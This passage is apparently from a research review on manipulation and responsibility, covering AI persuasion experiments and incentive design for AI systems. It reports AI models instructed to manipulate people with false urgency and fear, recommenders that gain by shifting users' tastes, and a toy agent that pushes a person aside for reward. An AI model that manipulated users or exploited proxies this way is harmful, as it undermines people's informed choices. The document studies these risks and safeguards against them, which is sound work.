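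These are mediation analyses, so they have the problem that Robins and Greenland identified. The researchers randomly assigned the stories but not the participants' beliefs about who made whom act. A participant who already felt sorry for the workers might both blame them less and agree more readily that the government had made them do it. Phillips and Shaw tested the reverse explanation in the third study and did not find a significant effect. However, the interval for their preferred explanation excluded zero by only 0.007, and the interval for the reverse one included it by only 0.002. The evidence from the later studies is stronger but has the same weakness.

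The last study, with 300 people, rules out the explanation that participants simply imagined a worse shortage when the government had a plan. They gave similar ratings in both versions to the claim that the situation had caused the workers to attack, but agreed more strongly that the government had made the workers attack when it had a plan (5.27 against 3.51).

The workers were equally hungry in both versions and had the same options. Participants were wrong to treat the planned shortage as more controlling if control depends only on a person's capacities and circumstances, but they may have been right if it also depends on whether someone else is directing the person's choice. A survey cannot show which view of control is correct, because both are compatible with the same ratings.

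### Which features of manipulation lower responsibility

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) separated the features of manipulation in seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one of its six stories, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman want to kill someone, so he knocks over the table and kills a man called Cedric, as the tourist planned. In the version with no manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman chooses to kill Cedric rather than be scalded.

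Each later experiment added one feature to what the first agent did. Participants rated the second person's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four:

| Feature of the first agent | Second person's rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation, compared with an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| Being human, but acting by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
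| Acting on purpose, without foreseeing the effects | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending what the second person does | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Achieving it by bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The second person's own conduct also varied between experiments, so only ratings in the same row are comparable. Being human, acting on purpose and foreseeing the second person's action made no statistically significant difference. Intending the action lowered the rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation in these versions, and intending the death lowered it by about a third. Bypassing lowered it by more than one standard deviation and was the only added feature that took it below the scale's midpoint of 4. Agreement that the person had exercised free will fell even further, from 5.23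 to 2.78.

Murray and Lombrozo argue that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the manipulation argument. If the manipulation bypasses the victim's reasoning, people agree that the victim isn't responsible. But ordinary deterministic causes don't bypass anyone's reasoning, so the no-difference thesis fails. If the manipulation doesn't bypass the victim's reasoning, people tend to hold the victim responsible, so the first premise fails. The dilemma works only if ordinary judgements are a good guide to responsibility, which not all philosophers in this debate accept.

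Other experiments support the same conclusion. Murray and Lombrozo describe a study by Adam Feltz, who tested Pereboom's four cases and got different ratings for each. Average ratings fell below the midpoint only when someone had manipulated Plum directly and on purpose. A brain tumour that had the same effect lowered them significantly less. Later experiments used a story about a woman called Sally, whose character had changed from good to bad. When psychologists had caused the change, 58% of participants in one group denied that she was responsible for what she did next, compared with about 3% when the psychologists had not been involved. Lower ratings of her free will explained the difference, but doubts about whether she was still the same person did not.

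The surgeon's fearful report is much more like the scalding coffee than the drug. The AI changes something in her surroundings, knowing how she is likely to react, and she then acts. If people judged her as they judged the businessman, they would think she was still responsible, but slightly less so because of the AI's plan. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Murray and Lombrozo acknowledge that the forms of bypassing in their stories are very rare in real life.

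Part of the reduction may be unrelated to control. In three of the experiments, the first agent was also rated lower when the second acted more deliberately. The businessman can't have controlled the tourist, because the tourist had already dropped the pill. People seem to give each agent less responsibility when another agent in the chain intends more of what happens. The effect on the manipulated person was significantly larger than the effect on the first agent only in the two experiments with bypassing.

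### Intentions as a sign of robustness

Murray and Lombrozo explain the ratings by the robustness of each agent's connection to the outcome, the same idea Deery and Nahmias apply to responsibility. A tourist determined to kill Cedric will try something else if the pill misses the cup, but a pigeon won't. The more likely the death was regardless of what the businessman wanted, the less it depends on him.

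This gives people who hold manipulator-focused views something to measure when an AI's intentions are in dispute. They can ask whether the AI would have changed its report if the first one had failed. Suppose the surgeon refuses after 20% of fearful reports. If the AI writes only one report, her refusal is final in those cases. If it keeps trying, and each new report persuades her in half of the remaining cases, two more reports raise the probability of surgery from 80% to 95%. Researchers could test for this persistence by making simulated surgeons harder to persuade and seeing whether the AI finds new ways to persuade them.

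This test would distinguish an AI that had merely picked up an alarming style from one that adapted its wording until the surgeon agreed, whatever either intended. But the two differ in how reliably they can get her to agree, not in how a single report affects her. If she gave in to the first fearful report, either AI would have frightened her equally.

### When the manipulator or adviser is an AI

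There is little direct evidence about AI manipulators. The closest experiment, one of the studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), recruited 160 people to judge stories in which an AI gives a human instructions. In one story, the AI tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does it. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the human about 83 and the AI 57 for causing the losses, and the human about 87 and the AI 57 for blame. These differences were fairly large (0.67 and 0.73 standard deviations). When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of the hacking, the human scored above 90 on both measures and the AI below 30.

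In an earlier study with the roles reversed, a person told an AI to hack the accounts, and the human's blame rating was again about 87. People therefore blamed the human as much for giving the order as for obeying it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants see humans as more autonomous than AI systems, and so as freer to depart from an instruction. That assumption is reasonable for a plain order to commit a crime, but it would be much less safe for a false or selective report, because the reader has no sign that there is anything to refuse.

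*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a study with real money, in which evaluators could give up some of their own to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished selfish behaviour less if it followed selfish advice than if there had been no advice, and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was an AI or a human, yet evaluators considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI rather than a human. Judgments of responsibility can therefore differ when punishment does not, and neither directly measures control.

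People may also attribute intentions to an AI, even though philosophers dispute whether it has them. In an experiment with 513 people, Kneer and Stuart described an agent that knowingly took a serious risk of harming others. Participants attributed similar mental states to the agent, and blamed it to a similar extent, whether it was a human, a group or a robot run by an AI. If people view an advising AI in the same way, they may think it planned the fearful report even when nobody intended it, and so judge the surgeon more leniently.

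The law can push their judgements in another direction. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, a scammer deceived a family with a cloned voice and a fake kidnapping. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

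Jurors had to reassign the AI's share because the total was always 100%, but they did not give all of it to the company. Depending on how the researchers counted, some of it moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The stories were the same in both rounds, so a deceived victim who received more fault in the second had been told the same lie and had the same chance to check it.

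## How far AI advice and persuasion move people's choices

The jurors judged stories in which the deception had already worked. Several experiments published in 2026 instead measured how much an AI's words change what real people believe or do. Their results range from large effects to no detectable effect, and depend largely on the AI's goal and what the researchers compared it with.

### Persuasion in conversation

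Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Random assignment decided whether they talked to an AI trying to persuade them, a human trying to do the same, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuaders raised agreement by these amounts:

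| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

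As with the surgeon's reports, the size of the effect depends on the reference action. The AI moved people 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, but only 4 or 5 points more than the debaters did. The smaller figure is relevant if a campaign replaces skilled human persuaders with an AI, and the larger one if the AI reaches people whom nobody would otherwise have tried to persuade.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive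 effect.

Accuracy mattered much less, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. Like the surgeon with the false report, they were reasoning normally from bad information.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

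The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity increased it by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

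### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The AI in the policy experiments had instructions to persuade by supplying information. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the effects of instructing an AI to manipulate people. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for a study of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the AI, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side.

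In one condition, the researchers instructed the AI to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers measured changes in belief and then tested behaviour, for example by asking participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations behind these requests were fictitious.

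Akbulut and colleagues distinguish an AI's propensity to manipulate, which is how often it tries, from its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. This model found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when the AI had only the goal.

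The AI therefore tried to manipulate people more than three times as often, but in the policy conversations this had no significant extra effect on what they believed or did. With either set of instructions, it changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to support a petition. The results for the other subjects were less uniform:

- **Investments.** Both versions of the AI outdid the cards at changing people's beliefs and getting them to invest a bonus. The instruction to manipulate added something only when the AI was strengthening a view that the person already leaned towards or had no view against.
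- **Supplements.** The AI with instructions to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version did. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Neither version had a significant effect on behaviour.

The researchers also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference, because the AI chose when to use each one. If it appealed to fear after people had started to resist, those appeals could be associated with failure even if they helped persuade people.

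Efficacy is also limited as a measure of manipulation because it counts every change of belief or behaviour in the intended direction, including changes that came from a good argument. A developer could use it to measure an AI's influence, but would need other evidence to show that the influence was manipulative.

### Advice to physicians

Physicians with a patient's records should be harder to steer than members of the public discussing an unfamiliar policy. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned each physician one of three types of AI advice and withheld it for one case as a baseline. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the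 AI's output.

| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers chose these cases for their complexity, and the AI gave poor advice in many of them. Physicians did not make significantly better or worse decisions with any type of advice than without advice, but they made significantly better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. Those who received a recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it.

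The physicians managed this even though the AI influenced their choices. The share who chose the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it. The advice also seems to have shifted some of them towards treatments it had not mentioned. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid management on one axis and drugs that raise blood pressure on the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step from the recommended one. With advice, this share rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good.

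The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was clearly significant. Under poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were also far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. Some physicians seem to have started from a weak recommendation and corrected it, often by accepting the AI's plan for fluids and changing the drugs. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would have counted these physicians as uninfluenced. The simulated clinicians in the work on agent-specific effects could only accept or override a proposal, so that work is of little use for understanding this kind of influence.

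The pattern also suggests that these physicians were still using their judgement. Their choices depended on the quality of the advice, much as the first surgeon's choices still depended on her patients' needs after a fearful report. But physicians who saw several options to consider chose the listed treatments more often whether the list was good or bad.

When the AI instead gave poor advice about what to avoid, the share of physicians choosing a treatment it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, a drop of almost three-quarters. Physicians could still have chosen any of these treatments. An adviser can therefore come close to removing an option without controlling what is available, and hospital records would show only that the physician chose something else.

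### When advice changes little

People can also think highly of advice and still behave much as they would have without it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they talked to ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The lottery was real, and everyone knew what kind of adviser they had been promised.

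People who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that advice had no effect is fairly weak, especially for the AI. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as under the researchers' specified alternative. The published averages and their margins of error are also compatible with a reduction of up to about £10.

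The participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. A high rating for being convincing therefore does not prove that the adviser convinced the participant. People who received advice had stated a provisional choice before the conversation, the kind of record that the Hoede–Bakker index requires. This provisional choice strongly predicted their final one.

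The AI may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the person was planning or doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Much of the influence may therefore have run from the person to the AI.

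This helps explain the contrast with the Save the Children experiment, where an AI had a large effect on donations. That AI was instructed to increase donations, while the one in the lottery study was told only that someone would ask for advice. The stakes and the charity also differed, so the comparison does not prove that the instructions caused the difference. It does show that a small effect in one setting is a poor guide to what a similar system could do with a different goal.

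People may also resist advice that arrives after they have decided. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different form of optional AI help. An "Advisor" suggested a move before the player made one, a "Coach" commented on a move the player had already drafted, and a "Delegate" moved for the player.

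With the Coach, only 30.5% of players changed a proposed trade after hearing the AI's comments. When responding to other players' offers, they kept their first decision to accept or reject 96% of the time. Zhu and colleagues write that players kept their decisions even when the AI recommended the opposite, but it is unclear whether the 96% covers only those disagreements. If it includes cases where the AI agreed, it overstates how firmly people resisted. Time pressure may also have contributed, since players had 60 seconds to propose a trade and the AI took more than ten seconds to reply.

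The Advisor had more influence. Of the players who asked for its help with a proposal, 70.6% submitted its suggestion unchanged. Advice may have more effect before a person has committed to a view. But players chose when to ask for help, and those who asked may have been more willing to follow it.

Resisting the AI may not have helped the players. Groups with access to the Advisor or the Coach gained no more from trading than groups in an earlier study that had no AI. Access to the Delegate raised a group's gains by 0.084 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, though this increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the Advisor for another game, while 19% would choose the Delegate. Many valued being able to overrule the AI.

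### A mediation analysis of silence

An AI can also influence how people treat its advice by sometimes withholding it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other received none on two of the middle decisions. The AI had told this second group at the start that it would give advice only when it was likely to help. The researchers had in fact chosen the two decisions at random, and all the advice was sound.

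On the last two decisions, both groups received advice on the same terms. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill most highly, 53.3% of answers changed to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given it. Among everyone else, the shares were 68.1% and 73.4%, respectively. Selective advice had a significantly more positive effect on the self-rated experts than on the others. This seems to be mainly because it prevented a decline, since self-rated experts who received constant advice became less willing to take it as the experiment went on.

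Wolczynski and colleagues estimated how much of the effect was due to cognitive burden, the mental effort of reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less burden with the selective AI (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the other group). This reduction accounted for an estimated increase of 2.3 percentage points in acceptance (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), only about 15% of the 15.1-point difference between the two groups of self-rated experts.

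The researchers nevertheless say that burden accounts for the effect, and they estimate a direct effect close to zero. But their model assumes that the direct effect is the same for self-rated experts and everyone else. If silence directly made experts more receptive and other people less so, the two effects could largely cancel out in the estimate.

The 2.3-point figure also depends on no unmeasured factor affecting both burden and acceptance, such as a distrust of AI that makes its advice both tiring and easy to reject. The researchers asked about burden only after the last decision, so rejecting the advice could have made the task seem harder. They acknowledge that, because of this timing, their result is consistent with the explanation but does not demonstrate it.

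Disagreement with the AI raises a further difficulty. During the first six decisions, the constant AI disagreed with participants about three times on average, and the selective AI about once. If disagreement affects both burden and acceptance, it is a common cause that the treatment itself alters, like the patient's fear in the surgeon's case. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between disagreement and later acceptance among the 55 self-rated experts who received constant advice, but they could easily have missed one in a group that small.

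### From the message to the outcome

Few of these experiments follow a choice through to its outcome. The persuasion and lottery studies stop at an attitude, a donation or a small commitment. The sepsis study rates the quality of each choice, but no patient received the treatments. The financial study checks the final answers against an answer key. Only the bargaining study follows decisions to a result that also depends on what other people do, which is the money won in a game.

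These experiments also don't separate the effects of content and framing. None of them assigned all four combinations of the two, as the hospital would have to do with its reports. In the sepsis study, the types of advice differed in both their format and the treatments they named. Instructing the AI to manipulate people changed its tactics, but it could also choose different facts. Limiting the AI to human speed and length cut the number of facts it gave, but also changed the pace of the conversation.

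A more direct test would remove the pressure and emotional wording from AI-written persuasive messages, leave every factual claim unchanged, and randomly assign people to read the original or the edited version. Existing results suggest that the edited messages might persuade almost as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders it beat, and in the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, more manipulation did not detectably increase influence. If the test confirmed this, a rule against manipulative language would do little to limit an AI's influence over people's choices, and checking whether its claims were true and complete would matter more.

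## Training an AI so that it gains nothing by steering people

If a rule against manipulative wording would do little to limit an AI's influence, developers could try to change what the AI gains from that influence. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher score, called the reward. If changing someone's mind leads to more reward, training will favour actions that do so, even if nobody intended this. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose calculating the reward so that the AI gets no credit for such changes.

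### A recommender that gains by changing tastes

A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. A recommender shows a user one article on each of two days, and its reward is the number of clicks. The user starts with varied tastes. A calm article leaves them as they were, but an angry one gives the user a taste for anger by the next day. The probability of a click depends on both the article and the taste:

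| | Varied taste | Taste for anger |
|---|---|---|
| Calm article | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Angry article | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the second day, the recommender shows whichever article the user is more likely to click. Starting with the calm article gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 expected clicks, and starting with the angry one gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Ordinary training therefore favours starting with the angry article, although the user is less likely to click it on the first day.

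Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give this kind of motive a formal definition. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph that marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, however it acts optimally, there is some alternative decision d for which

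E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent can observe when it decides. Here U(X(d)) is the utility if the agent acts as it does but X takes the value it would have had after d. The recommender's best choice is the angry article, with an expected utility of 1.4. If the user's taste had instead stayed as the calm article would have left it, the expected utility would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The two values differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on taste. As Everitt and colleagues note, this is a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X.

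They also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. No such path runs through the user's taste before the first day, because the recommender cannot influence that taste, even though it might benefit from a different one. This test can rule out the incentive for every choice of probabilities, but it cannot confirm that a design creates one, because when a path exists, some probabilities create the incentive and others don't. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

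### Things that are hard to reward and easy to harm

Penalising an AI for harmful changes to people's tastes would require someone to specify which changes are harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily damaged by deliberate action). They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

Something can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of people's political views, or designers may not trust themselves to write one. The law may forbid a reward that is easy to write, such as one for moving a share price. The delicate part may be the mechanism that issues the reward, in which case an AI that altered it could also disable the penalty for doing so. Designers may also want to separate roles, much as judges may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

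Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change it. The recommender is rewarded only for clicks, but it still gains by changing the user's taste.

### Reward as if the taste had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues therefore train the AI on a path-specific objective, which is the effect of its action on reward along the paths that avoid the delicate variables. The designer chooses a default action, ā, and works out what values the delicate variables, Z, would have had after it. The AI's score for an action a is then

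E[U(a, Z(ā))].

The action keeps all its other consequences, but the delicate variables behave as if the AI had taken the default action.

Suppose the default is the calm article. It still scores 1.2, but the angry one now scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, because its second-day clicks are calculated from the varied taste that the calm article would have left. Switching from the calm article to the angry one adds 0.2 clicks in total, with 0.3 coming through the user's taste and −0.1 by the other route. Ordinary training counts both parts, while the path-specific objective counts only the −0.1, so the recommender learns to show the calm article. The altered model has no arrow from the action to taste, so by the graphical test the incentive is gone.

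The AI can still respond to the user's current taste. If friends gave the user a taste for anger overnight, the recommender would show an angry article on the second day. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the same behaviour in a small game, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. With ordinary training, the agent pushes the person in and earns 10. When it is trained with the person's position as the delicate variable, it goes the long way and earns 1.

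The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The agent would not push the person in on purpose to create this opportunity, but it had no reason not to use it after an accident.

There are three ways to fill in the default values:

- **Policy baseline.** Simulate what would have happened if a trusted policy had been choosing the actions. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled method, but it needs a good simulator.
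- **State baseline.** Apply a rule about how the delicate variable usually changes by itself.
- **Fixed state.** Freeze the variable at a recorded value, which works best if it would have changed little anyway.

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a fixed-state version for recommenders. They would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. To keep the influence of earlier posts out of the model, they suggest training it on data from users who have each seen only one post.

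### The test in a simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulated users become more interested in any type of article they are shown, and visit more often when they like what they see. The recommenders learn only to predict the next click, so they should not discover the long-term benefit of changing users' interests.

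Krueger and colleagues found that a common addition to training could reveal the benefit of steering users. Population-based training runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%. A developer who tested a weak recommender could therefore miss a problem that a stronger one would have.

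Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between separate copies of the simulation, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news service.

In their own experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ran 20 copies of the simulation for 2,000 steps, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it with each of the three baselines in turn.

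All three reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as it had before, and training took less than 15% longer. The results cover 100 random seeds, but the size of the reduction appears only in graphs. Moving the learners between copies slowed the drift at first but led to more drift later.

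Users' interests still drifted under every method, even when articles were chosen at random, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up this drift by repeatedly showing users the same topics, whether or not it has anything to gain. In this early experiment with very simple simulated users, the influence on their interests was reduced but not eliminated.

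### Influence without a motive

An AI trained to have no motive to influence someone can still influence them. Suppose that in the two-day example, a user with varied tastes clicks the angry article with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Under the path-specific objective, the calm article scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and the angry one 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The recommender now shows the angry article because the user is more likely to click it today. Ordinary training would choose the same article, with an expected 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 clicks, and the user acquires the same taste for anger in both cases.

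Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already cope with influences from many directions. A recommender, though, can affect the same person every day. Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability is hard to prove, and that the content someone finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

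Rewarding the AI instead for keeping people's preferences as they are might be worse. Krueger and colleagues often prefer an AI with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. An AI with a reason to preserve a user's opinions might hide news that would change them.

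The recovery example has the same difficulty. The framed report came with intensive aftercare and the plain report with ordinary aftercare. If we treat the surgeon's choice as delicate and the plain report as the default, the framed report scores 0.48 and the plain one 0.26. The AI would therefore write framed reports for the sake of the aftercare, and the surgeon would still operate 80% of the time instead of 30%. If the AI could choose the wording and the aftercare separately, it would choose intensive aftercare and have no incentive either to alarm the surgeon or to avoid alarming her.

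Whether this protects the surgeon's control depends on why manipulation undermines control. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An AI with a path-specific objective would not intend the surgeon's choice in this sense. This matters on manipulator-focused views, on which the problem is another agent's plan. If we judge her control by her own capacities, the AI's objective makes no difference, because she reads the same alarming report.

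### When another variable stands in for the protected one

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection to Carey and colleagues' proposal. The AI may still behave as if it were manipulating people, because some unprotected variable carries the same information as the protected one.

In their example, a game company's AI chooses a new player's first opponent, and its reward is what the player then spends on a weapon. A sword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the sword costs, say, £2 and the mace £10. A player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To prevent this, the company calculates the reward as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. Since the player originally thought the two weapons equally good, the AI should predict that they will buy the cheaper sword.

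However, losing to the mace also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the AI's data, every player who has learned about the mace has also come to overrate it. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

- Players buy the weapon they rank highest. A player with mace skills and the original ranking would then spend £2, and the protection works.
- Players buy the weapon they have learned to use. The same player would then spend £10, and the AI goes on choosing opponents with maces.

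Nothing in the data favours the first explanation, because the AI has never seen a player with mace skills and the original ranking. If the expensive weapon were another sword, players would learn the same skills from either opponent, and the problem would not arise. More data might include a few players who learned about the mace without overrating it, but they would probably be unusual. For example, an artist might buy the mace for its looks, and the AI could end up choosing everyone's opponents based on that artist's behaviour.

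The researchers behind the incentive framework agreed that an AI without a control incentive on a variable could still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the reward are statistically related. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than a side effect, since the AI can learn to act exactly as a manipulator would. The 2021 paper renamed Carey and colleagues' "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive", to make clear that the term covers only influence that serves as a means, but the new name doesn't answer his objection. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a "proxy" for it.

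The company could protect the player's skills as well as the ranking. The AI would then get no credit for teaching anyone to play, even though teaching is a legitimate way to sell weapons. Each further variable the company protected would take away more of the AI's useful work, until its choice of opponents was no better than random.

### What experiments cannot settle

The path-specific objective is also hard to measure. Suppose the first article affects whether the user comes back the next day, and coming back affects both the user's taste and the number of clicks. The objective has to count the return visit's effect on clicks but ignore its effect on taste. This makes the visit a recanting witness, so experiments cannot in general determine the objective's value. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem applies to all but one-step effects. In a simulator, developers can calculate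 the objective by making further assumptions about chance.

An inaccurate baseline matters less for training than for attribution. A court that wants to know how much of an outcome came through the surgeon needs the right number. A developer mainly needs the AI to gain nothing by changing the delicate variable, and all three baselines achieve this even if they are inaccurate. A recommender that wrongly estimates the user's default taste may recommend the wrong articles, but it still gains nothing by changing the user's real taste.

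That reply assumes that the AI's actions cannot affect the estimate. If developers estimate "original" tastes from the clicks of people the recommender has already influenced, that influence enters the reward through the data. Developers also need the right causal graph and some way to observe states of mind, and deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

### The cost of ignoring a route

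Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, criticize objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI, because these give the AI no credit for changing people, even when the change helps them. Helpful influence may be the main reason to use a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues also show that such objectives can lead to bad influence. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that judges outcomes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Similarly, an AI that judges outcomes by the original preferences of someone who believes in conspiracy theories will keep supplying those theories, and may draw the person back if they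 begin to lose interest. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

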